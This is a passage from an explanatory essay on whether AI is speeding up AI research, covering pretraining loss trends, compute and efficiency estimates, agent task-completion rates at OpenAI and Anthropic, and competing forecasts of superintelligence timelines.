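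AI help with research could have caused that, but so could a delay. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. *gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) argues that OpenAI had trouble with larger pretraining runs for about two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of ordinary human research all at once, on computers it already had. On that account, much of the seven-fold difference comes from an unusually slow earlier period. Averaged over both periods, METR's lines fall by about 0.05 a year.

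Measurement problems might explain some of it too. There is little test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so they could have hidden some progress in the slow period if the figures don't correct for the change.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a loss curve for Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Models therefore improved a great deal in the years when loss barely moved,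 because OpenAI had found a different kind of change to make.

### What computing, researchers and ideas contribute

Matching the loss of GPT-2, a model from 2019, took about 700 times less computing in 2026 than in 2019, so better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The stock of chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If the computing used for training grew as fast as the stock of chips and efficiency tripled each year, better methods and more computing would each account for about half the growth in effective compute. If efficiency grew tenfold each year instead, better methods would account for about two-thirds.

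Pretraining and later training may also contribute about equally. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all downloadable models (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). The figure may differ for companies that keep their models private.

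Separating ideas from computing is partly artificial, because finding ideas takes computing. By one estimate, OpenAI used a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. An attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing was inconclusive. There is no public data on how much computing companies use to run AI researchers.

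Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines these factors to estimate how much AI must be helping at Anthropic. A METR investigation had found that the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year, and that AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace had continued. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

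- Computing hasn't sped up, so better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If they used to supply half of it, they must now arrive three times as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
- Finding methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of the amount of work, so tripling it takes nine times the work.
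- Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the amount of work has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

Allowing for uncertainty at each step, Cotra estimates about ten times as much work as people could do without AI. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times as much. If those figures are right, rising difficulty hasn't stopped Anthropic, but doubling progress has required a very large increase in research work.

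Other explanations of the doubling attribute less of it to help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onward), a comment thread, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed once, in 2024, when the company introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's speed-up could be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case it wouldn't compound.

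The research group Epoch AI also found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. Three of its four measures of ability sped up, but the fourth, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that Anthropic's scores fit a single jump when the company introduced a larger model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump that came from a larger model is not evidence that AI has sped up research.

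Much of the evidence METR considered most informative is confidential, so outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations.

### How much research agents do alone

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents, working without help, completed about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Chan and colleagues reported that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

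These numbers are rising fast, but they don't fit easily with a tenfold gain in researchers' work. If agents did 46% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.85 times as fast. At 26% it would go 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold gain would require agents to do at least 90% of the work, or to speed up the work left to people. Agents probably do speed up that work, since a half-finished solution can save time, but these figures don't measure by how much. OpenAI's figure also covers only the tasks people chose to give to agents.

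*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with forecasts based on benchmarks. The forecasts estimate the longest task, measured in human working time, that agents can complete at least 80% of the time. One common method's estimate is 33 times as long as OpenAI's data support and 41 times as long as Google's data support. The gap widened between June and October. This suggests that benchmark results exaggerate how much of the research agents can take over, though agents can fall short of a forecast and still be improving quickly.

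### The dispute over what comes next

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Pachocki thinks a sudden rush of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Cotra calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

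The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), on Patel's podcast, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

Under the growth model, people can agree on recent progress and still disagree by a decade about how long future gains will take. In the earlier table, a 32-fold gain in efficiency takes a little over two years when *r* is 2 and more than 13 years when it is 0.67. Current estimates allow both values of *r*.

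The disagreement also depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little computing power, so an AI system can make many attempts and learn from each failure. Some AI research is similar, such as making a model run faster on the same chips. A new neural network design is harder to judge, because its advantage may appear only in a training run that takes months and uses a large share of a company's computers. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes little time and computing power.
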